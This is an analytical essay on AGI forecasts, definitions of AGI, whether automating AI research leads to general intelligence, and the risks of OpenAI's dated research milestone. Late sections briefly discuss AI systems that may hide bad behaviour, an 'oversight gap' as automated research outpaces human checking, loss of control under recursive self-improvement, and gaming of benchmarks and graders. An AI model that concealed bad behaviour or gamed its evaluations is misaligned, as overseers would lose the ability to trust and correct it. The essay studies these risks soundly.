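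He also noted that the people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled. Skilled people finish faster, so those tasks may be harder than their recorded times suggest. A model that improves only on short tasks gets a steeper curve, which can lower its horizon even though the model is strictly better. Kokotajlo guessed that neither problem made a huge difference in practice.

### Turning a horizon into a date

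The AI Futures Project estimates when an automated coder will arrive by choosing the horizon such a coder would need and working out how soon models will reach it. The simplest method is to count doublings. If the 80 per cent horizon is two hours now and an automated coder needs one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 40 months.

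The authors think the doubling time may not stay constant. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, and steady doubling could never achieve that. They therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The next table compares the two assumptions, using a 10 per cent reduction in time per doubling as an example.

| 80 per cent horizon needed | Doublings from two hours | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time |
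|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 125 working years | 17 | 68 months | 33 months |

The higher requirement adds 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only seven if each doubling is faster than the last. If METR stopped measuring the horizon, forecasters could no longer tell whether it was growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that steady growth at his earlier doubling time would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

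The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research, but the required horizon is largely a guess. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his figure from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, while Lifland's was 125 years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies. The uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.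 Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo took a lower bound of about 1.04 from a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. He found it striking that all three methods gave almost the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

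### Comparing the forecasts of 2026

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April | Mid-2030 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July | October 2032 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

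In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier overall. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster there, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, so his median is before that date. Metaculus's estimate for AGI had already moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that it does, so it implies only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The median date for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting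 record on other questions, was 2047.

The forecasts also treat a deliberate slowdown differently. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Metaculus asks when something will actually happen, so new laws or company pauses would delay the date.

Comparing answers from the same people helps show how much the definition matters. The forecast dates for Metaculus's two questions, which drew about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, are about four years apart, probably because one has harder criteria, including the robot. Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding and for TED-AI, meaning expert ability at virtually everything, are only roughly a year apart. A comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts his median for TED-AI less than two and a half years after August 2026, so before about March 2029.

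Researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to adoption, because full automation also requires businesses to use the technology. But the AI Futures Project summarises the second definition as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which requires only that machines could do the work. On that reading, a machine that outperformed people at every task would already come close to meeting the second definition, and much of the gap would come from how the survey asked its questions.

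Forecasters' answers to the same question depend heavily on their views of progress. Lifland used the model to break down his disagreement with Kokotajlo. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Changing the required horizon from 1 to 125 years moved it to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's own result from the model. He then added about half a year for things the model might have missed.

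The four months from the doubling time clearly reflect a disagreement about progress. The 14 months from the required horizon are harder to classify, because both men use the same definition but disagree about which measurement would satisfy it. Lifland thinks an automated coder would have to be more reliable, and he has a different way of counting the time for work that many people do in parallel.

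Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to progress. TED-AI and the institute's AGI are both demanding standards for mental work, yet Kokotajlo's date is more than 20 years earlier than the experts'. The word "every" in the institute's definition could explain some of this gap, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay AGI. But Metaculus's question requires a robot, which the institute's does not, and its forecast of October 2032 is still 18 years earlier than the experts' date. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

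Experts can disagree just as much about a question with almost no ambiguity. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts surveyed gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

Which of two forecasters is more optimistic can depend on the milestone. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. Someone who thinks coding is unusually easy to automate would give dates like these, but their answer to a single question about AGI would not show that view.

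### When the criteria are met and the question stays open

In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book credited to a computer program called Racter. A forecast about the first published book by a computer would have resolved that year. But the book was a collection of odd fragments that interested people mainly because of its author, and it provided very little evidence about whether machines could write.

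More recently, another reader of the April update suggested replacing the automated coder milestone with the point at which a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its staff. This is much easier to check, but OpenAI may have passed it already. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in November 2026, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, more than most software engineers earn. Yet its agents completed only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Heavy spending shows that researchers find agents useful alongside people, but not that they prefer agents to people.

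Looser criteria make it easier to claim success. The writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra disagreed because the model couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit, and AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job. But she didn't think the argument was very interesting, and settling it would not have shown when AI could sustain itself without people.

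A forecast can also miss its stated criteria when its authors think it was broadly right. *AI 2027* predicted how prominent AI would become in public opinion, as measured by a particular survey. The survey showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent to the authors, who wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader replied that the prediction had failed in spirit too, since the public had largely ignored the Hugging Face incident. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over his impressions.

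Even with a well-chosen milestone, it may be unclear what would happen after AI reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon become fast enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Their estimate was 8 per cent, and it rose to only 18 per cent when they were asked to imagine that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

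## Whether automating AI research amounts to general intelligence

AI research can produce better AI, so many people in the field expect AGI to follow soon after AI systems can do that research by themselves. Others think automating AI research would matter even if AGI never followed. Neither view settles whether an automated AI researcher would itself be generally intelligent.

### A strong argument and a weaker one

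Suppose an AI system can do all of AI research but can't remember what it did last week. It could study the problem as human researchers do, design a better kind of memory, and train a successor that has it. The successor could then work on its own worst weakness, and so on until no human ability was missing. This strong argument has three premises:

- The system can do all of AI research, including the parts that people find hardest.
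- AI research can supply every ability that general intelligence requires.
- The improvements come quickly enough for AGI to follow soon.

Even if all three are true, the system need not be AGI when it first appears, because the argument is only about what the system will build.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He has in mind a system that could plausibly build its own successor, but he doesn't specify what else the successor could do.

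The weaker argument includes no claim about AGI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), which could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of specialised ones that write papers, check them for errors, or manage the work. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the debate over AGI because he thinks something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

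PASTA covers every science, so anyone who applies the weaker argument to AI research alone has to explain why the effects would spread beyond that field. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science, though it reports no test of this. A simpler explanation is that faster AI research would produce stronger models for many purposes, including dangerous ones. The safety thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reflect this concern, and a system could cross them without being general.

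### Doing all of the research, and doing it quickly

A system that does almost all of AI research may have much less effect than one that does all of it. Another post on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, warns that even a small gap in what AI can automate could make a large difference. One reason is that the remaining human work limits the overall speed, as in the bottleneck formula.

The gap could also be in the part of research that AGI depends on. AGI might require a new way of learning, as different from current methods as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was from earlier ones. A system that could only refine existing methods might make them far more efficient without ever finding the new one.

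Anthropic replies that such ideas arrive years apart, and that in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair description of recent history, but the remaining steps to AGI may be of a different kind. Anthropic itself describes a future in which progress stalls until someone finds a new design, although it considers this unlikely. A system that began with routine work might also gradually close the gap by training successors that were better at original research.

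Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives some support to the premise about speed. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to keep it improving. The software probably improves faster, so in the report's model progress would accelerate once AI did the research. The first systems to automate AI development fully could then create much more advanced AI within months, without any extra computing power. Forethought expects two constraints to slow this down. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Naam, by contrast, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI is still several times too weak to sustain itself.

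But faster progress in software doesn't necessarily bring broader ability. A model could become twice as good at programming every few months without learning anything about nursing.

### Abilities that are hard to practise in a data centre

AI research suits the way developers train models, because code and experiment logs record much of the work and many experiments return a score within hours. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most other work lacks these advantages, so a system that had automated AI research would not quickly become good at everything else.

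Reed thinks current models are uneven because they become good at whatever they practise. For most tasks, AI companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. The internet is full of advice on the card game Dominion, for example, and Claude writes convincingly about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is an exception, because published code is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, meaning that no public archive shows step by step how founders persuade investors, the way GitHub shows how software is written.

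An automated researcher might invent a way of learning from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no examples. The system might also generate its own practice problems, as chess programs do by playing against themselves. But the rules of chess determine who won each game, while a system that simulates a sales negotiation has to estimate what the customer would have accepted.

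Even in programming, automatic grading can mislead. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A system cut off from real users could therefore keep raising its test scores without becoming more useful. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

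This is a serious objection to the premise that AI research can supply every missing ability. But Reed admits that part of his case is a guess, and he is arguing against something more ambitious than AGI. He doubts that an isolated data centre would soon produce superintelligence in every field, able to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company. Most well-educated adults can't do these things. Some abilities that GPT-5 lacked in the tests in *A Definition of AGI*, such as long-term memory, are also easy to check inside the data centre.

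Reed's objection is stronger against definitions based on paid work, because such work often depends on how customers, patients or colleagues react. A defender of the strong argument might reply that the system only needs to learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that the system could develop a good method for learning on the job without a variety of real problems to test the method on. Games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 would provide only some of that variety.

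However, AI companies already have many customers, so their systems don't have to improve in isolation. Reed accepts that deployment could provide the missing practice. In that case, AGI could still follow from automated research, but how soon would depend on how fast businesses adopted AI and shared their data.

Physical ability raises a similar problem. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separates three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips. Only building chips involves robots, so a system with no body could still speed up AI research a great deal, but it would not meet a definition of AGI that includes physical work. Anthropic thinks capable robots might quickly follow, but notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

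### Whether research requires general judgement

Defenders of the strong argument can also reply that Reed's picture of AI research is too narrow. The leader of a research project has to decide which question matters, what evidence would answer it, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. These decisions seem to need the kind of judgement people use everywhere. If so, an AI that programmed brilliantly but lacked that judgement would not have automated AI research.

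The reply is right that the milestone requires much more than coding, but good judgement in one field may not carry over to others. An experienced AI researcher may see at a glance that a training run has gone wrong but have no idea whether a child's rash is serious. Researchers develop this judgement over years of work on similar problems, which fits Reed's view that ability comes from practice. A system could learn it from millions of AI experiments and still not know how to assess a patient's symptoms.

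### AGI without AI research

A system could also be an AGI without being able to do AI research at the frontier. *A Definition of AGI* allows for this by putting "Recursive AI" in its own category, but other definitions differ.

| Definition of AGI | Must AGI be able to do AI research? | Would an automated AI researcher qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No, since most such adults can't | Only if it also had abilities such as hearing and long-term memory |
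| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No, since AI research is a tiny share of all work | Only if it could also do most other work |
| Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, since AI research is one of these occupations | Only if it could also do all the others |
| Learns any skill people can, as efficiently as they do | Yes, at least after training | Only if it learned other skills as efficiently |

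Automating AI research is not sufficient for general intelligence under any of these definitions, and only two of them require it. But automated AI research and general intelligence might arrive close together. A system that could learn like an educated adult could study machine learning, and its developers could copy whichever version became best at it.

### The milestones that AI researchers named

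Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually becomes able to do research by itself. One company scientist said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". But 15 of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas, and that the difficulty was telling good ones from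 bad. A doctoral student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

The interviewers also asked which milestones would show that progress was speeding up, or would change the researcher's mind. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. Some of the more specific answers were:

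| Milestone | What it would mainly show |
|---|---|
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code without an error | Programming skill |
| AI can do software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Ability to finish long tasks |
| A system trains a model with 7 billion parameters, with very little human help | Ability to run the whole process at least once |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Acceleration |
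| AI proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and confirms that it works on a large model | Original research |
| Models get better at judging research ideas in an unfamiliar field | Judgement that transfers |
| Models become less uneven across subjects | Breadth |

Only the last two have much bearing on general intelligence. The researcher who suggested the last one, a startup founder, reasoned that a system with serious weaknesses could get stuck on them, while one with even abilities could improve in every way it needed to. If he is right, a system may have to be fairly general before it can keep improving itself. The strong argument assumes instead that self-improvement comes first and produces the generality.

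Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other risks, which is closer to the weaker argument than to the strong one. The study's definition was also broad, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. Current agents arguably already do this, so concern about such systems doesn't imply a belief that AGI will follow.

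The sample was not random, and seven participants were found by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. People at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen recent progress firsthand, but some participants noted that people who believe in automation are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies want to impress investors.

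### Agents and two unpublished research questions

The distinction between having ideas and carrying them out is easier to examine when an agent has to do both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

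One question was whether developers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model, additional money for chips, and full web access.

The personality paper received a 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the alarm paper received a 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, in the harness. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

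The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

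AI reviewers criticised the agents' successive drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, in case the first harness had caused the failures. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a suitable real-world dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution.

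The project used only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The project also didn't give human researchers the same questions and six days, so the scores don't show how far the agents were from matching humans under equal conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, the agents mainly failed at judging evidence, managing time, remembering instructions and knowing when to start again. Those skills are useful in almost any job, which supports the view that leading research takes some general ability.

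Agents did much better in an experiment by Anthropic on how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents could also tell from the score whether an idea had worked, whereas agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

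### From doing research to directing it

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research session. The company used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

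Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, these figures don't mean Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time.

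These two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do over a whole project. If one decision in five were like the detours (64 per cent success) and the rest were like the strong choices (20 per cent), the model would have the better idea about 29 per cent of the time. It would have the better idea on most decisions only if more than about two-thirds of them were like the detours.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because it compares models on the same set of moments. It suggests that Claude is improving at small research decisions, and Anthropic treats it as an early sign that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. But a person had already chosen the problem in these sessions. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also made sensible small corrections, such as rerunning experiments and adding checks, but they continued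 with projects they should have abandoned. A model could keep getting better at choosing next steps and still lead a research project poorly.

Anthropic argues that AI would speed up research even if it never developed good taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. That supports the weaker argument, which requires only that AI have large effects. The strong argument also requires AI to direct the work, and there is little evidence that it can. One OpenAI researcher credited the company's coding agent with key insights, but the data on OpenAI's research intern mostly concern tasks that a person has already defined. These data show how much of the work agents can take over, but they provide very little evidence about whether agents have the judgement that would make an automated AI researcher resemble a general intelligence.

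## What a dated research milestone gains and what it risks

An automated AI researcher might fall well short of AGI and still be a better goal to announce, as long as people can tell whether a company has built one. Readers can use the six questions for any milestone to compare OpenAI's target with the other definitions and measures.

| Case | What is done? | Compared with whom? | With how much human help? | How reliably? | Judged by whom? | By when? |
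|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not specified further | Little ("highly autonomous") | Not specified | OpenAI | No date |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Tests in ten mental domains | A well-educated adult | Not specified | Full marks in every domain | Anyone who applies the tests | No date |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | People who finished each level | None; the harness sets the system's memory | Score based on number of actions | ARC Prize | No date |
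| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Larger research projects | Not specified | "Under human supervision" | Not specified | Not specified | March 2028 |
| Anthropic's index | Its own AI research and development | Nobody | Graded from AL0 to AL5 | Not specified | Claude models | Repeated readings |
| Anthropic's safety threshold | All its researchers' work, or doubled progress | Its own staff, or its earlier pace | None, if AI replaces the staff | Not specified | Anthropic, with outside review | No date |
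| Automated coder | All of an AI project's coding | The project's coding staff | None from human coders | Not specified | Not specified | Forecasts only |

OpenAI's target is the only case in the table with a deadline, but it leaves three of the other five questions open. The ARC games have the fullest answers, including a judge that doesn't sell the systems it tests. They are also small puzzles with definite rules. Research projects matter far more, but they can take months and experts may disagree about the results, so a pass mark is harder to set.

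Anthropic's index accounts best for human help, because its levels distinguish close direction from light supervision. OpenAI could use those levels and require, for example, that its automated researcher complete a given share of projects at AL4. People would then know roughly what "under human supervision" means.

### What a date adds

A claim with a date can be proven wrong. In April 2028, people will be able to ask whether OpenAI's automated researcher exists, whereas OpenAI's charter sets no date for AGI. But a dated claim can be proven wrong only if it is worded firmly, and OpenAI's June 2026 version is not.

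A date also helps people outside the company plan. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. A ministry could treat March 2028 as an early scenario and check whether its laws and technical staff would be ready, even if it thought OpenAI was too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s, and OpenAI's target was only 29 months away when it was announced.

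The capability itself deserves attention because faster AI research could change the order in which other abilities arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that predicts when and how someone might carry out an attack with biological or other weapons. If such forecasting is easier to automate than helping someone with the weapons, faster research would strengthen defences. But safety research could fall behind because safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because AI systems may hide bad behaviour.

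### When the developer writes the test and marks it

OpenAI defined the research intern, chose the measurements and then announced that it had reached the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes DAF-AGI, a framework for judging claims about AGI. The framework records such arrangements alongside a definition's technical quality. It groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position for critics who refuse to set a threshold.

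He demonstrates the framework on the typical claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

| Family | What counts | Example | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better results than people on a set of tasks | Popular claims that AGI is here | Yes, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
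| Levels of capability | A place on a scale of depth and breadth | Google DeepMind's levels | No, the systems are only "emerging" |
| Psychometric | Matching people across a full set of mental abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | No |
| Learning efficiency | Learning new tasks quickly | ARC-AGI | No |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since no single definition will do | Critics of the term | The critics decline to answer |

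These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra. But newer evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the first and fourth rows. Both can use a "well-educated adult" for comparison, but one requires a system to beat that adult at some tasks and the other requires it to match the adult at everything. Someone who makes the claim without saying which standard they mean can apply the easier test and still use the more impressive label.

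Aguilera Briones rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it states how far the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison
- whether it keeps the same meaning over time

He does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences between them. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, who may revise it, and what the revisers must disclose.

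OpenAI's 2028 target does poorly on the audit. OpenAI wrote the target and would gain from announcing success. It has not named an outside certifier or a means of appeal. It has also changed the description from a system that works autonomously to one that works under supervision, without making clear which version will count. Under the framework's stability rule, a revision should leave a record and should not apply to results already known.

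A definition isn't wrong just because whoever wrote it has a stake in the result, as Aguilera Briones emphasises. OpenAI knows its own research better than anyone, so it may be best placed to write a difficult test. It could write the test and let someone else mark it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft briefly had such an arrangement for AGI.

How strict a milestone is should also depend on its purpose. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for public verdicts and says that a definition meant to trigger protective action should tolerate false alarms. A company should therefore have strong evidence before it announces an automated researcher, but its safety team should act on much weaker evidence.

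The framework has had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree. The audit is the more useful part for a research milestone, because most of its questions can be answered from documented facts.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a poor one when it is made a target, could apply to the amount of code that researchers write. Before AI agents, a team that wrote more code was often testing more ideas. If a company rewards code volume, agents can write more code without testing more ideas, and code volume no longer indicates progress.

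The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the coding platform GitHub was handling 275 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week by mid-2026, and that Claude Code alone made 2.6 million public ones. An agent that saves its work ten times instead of once produces ten times as many commits from the same work. OpenAI concedes that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. There is no public evidence that staff at either company inflate these figures, but a deadline gives them a reason to prefer figures that rise.

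The target for 2028 could distort research in less obvious ways. A team could report that AI completes more projects by dividing one hard project into six easy ones, or by choosing topics on which a computer can score the results. Something similar already happens with benchmarks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers keep chasing top scores because these bring money and reputation, even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.

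A developer can reduce the problem by measuring something harder to fake. OpenAI thinks success on the tasks researchers actually set could be a more useful measure than the volume of code, though harder to validate. Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures with different weaknesses. If a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while people find more defects in AI's work, that is a warning the company would miss if it tracked only one of the two. A developer could also test its AI on projects that outsiders choose at the last moment, which would be hard to prepare for without making the AI a better researcher.

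### A deadline can encourage a race

Many safety experts fear the capability OpenAI is aiming for. According to Fortune (2026), they doubt that alignment work would keep up with recursive self-improvement, and worry that people could quickly lose the ability to control AI systems. Some researchers hope that the same process would produce a breakthrough in alignment, but a company hurrying to meet a date may go ahead before knowing whether it will.

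If two companies each expect the other to release first, both may skip an extra six months of safety checks, even though both would prefer that neither did. A published date can make this worse, because it shows a rival how fast it has to move, and the company that set the date would be embarrassed to miss it. The pressure would be strongest around a stock market listing.

It is unclear how much the date contributes to the race. Chan and colleagues note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", so OpenAI's rivals already had the idea. If OpenAI had kept its date secret, the companies would still have competed, and governments would have had less warning. OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026 despite its target, but researchers moved much of the computing power to other models.

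A better-worded target could remove some of the pressure. OpenAI says it aims to "safely build" the researcher, but doesn't specify which safety test the system must pass by March 2028. It could add that the deadline moves back by the length of any pause that outside evaluators consider necessary, so that a delay for safety wouldn't count as a failure. This would do little to reduce pressure from competitors, which is why Anthropic has called for a global mechanism, verifiable by companies and governments, to slow or pause development.

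### Effects that one milestone can hide

A company could reach the milestone on time, and the effects on everyone else could still be very good or very bad. Chan and colleagues point out that fast progress could displace workers before they have time to retrain. It could also leave a few people in control of AI development, since a company that needs few researchers has fewer people who might object to a dangerous decision.

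They also define an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a week that need checking and its staff check 600, leaving a gap of 400. The company then automates more of its research, and the agents make 3,000 such changes a week. If new AI tools help staff check 2,800, the gap falls to 200. If the company has cut its staff and they check only 500, the gap rises to 2,500. The company might qualify as having an automated researcher in either case.

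One milestone can't cover all this, so the remedy is to publish other figures beside it. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen, including the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. These measures are less exciting than an announcement, so the public may hear about the milestone and little else.

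### Critics of any finish line

Other critics think the field should stop looking for a point at which AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion proved that it worked and its use had immediate effects. They expect AGI to have neither property, partly because businesses will need time to change how they work before AI has its full effect.

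They find a fault in each way of defining AGI:

- A definition based on effects describes the world more than the system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients.
- A definition based on how a system works inside is difficult to check.
- A definition based on test results encourages developers to beat the tests without making anything useful.

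Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration has no implications for business or policy. The second claim was too strong in May 2025, when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had its AGI clause, but it is much more accurate now that the clause is gone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption has less force against a research milestone, because an AI company can use an automated researcher on the day it builds one, without waiting for hospitals or schools to reorganise. They doubt that AI research could accelerate without limit, because it needs computing power and real-world data, and because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They observe that definitions of AGI don't provide such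 warning, since either AGI or recursive self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

Their objection to test results applies fully to narrow milestones. So does their distinction between capability, which belongs to the system, and power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. The phrase "under human supervision" describes both capability and power, so OpenAI could move closer to its target, or further from it, by changing how much its staff let agents do, without changing the model.

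Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the field's guiding goal, or "north star". They argue that the word gives a false impression of agreement, encourages vague experiments, and presents choices about values as technical ones. They say the goal also lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for, and leaves out most of the people AI affects. They add that incentives and luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. They recommend setting many specific goals and letting many groups influence them.

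An automated AI researcher satisfies the first recommendation better than AGI does, but not the other two. OpenAI chose the goal by itself and has called it its "North Star". Automating AI research before, say, malaria research is also a choice about values. OpenAI argues that better AI would help with many problems later, which is close to the appeal to generality that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distrust.

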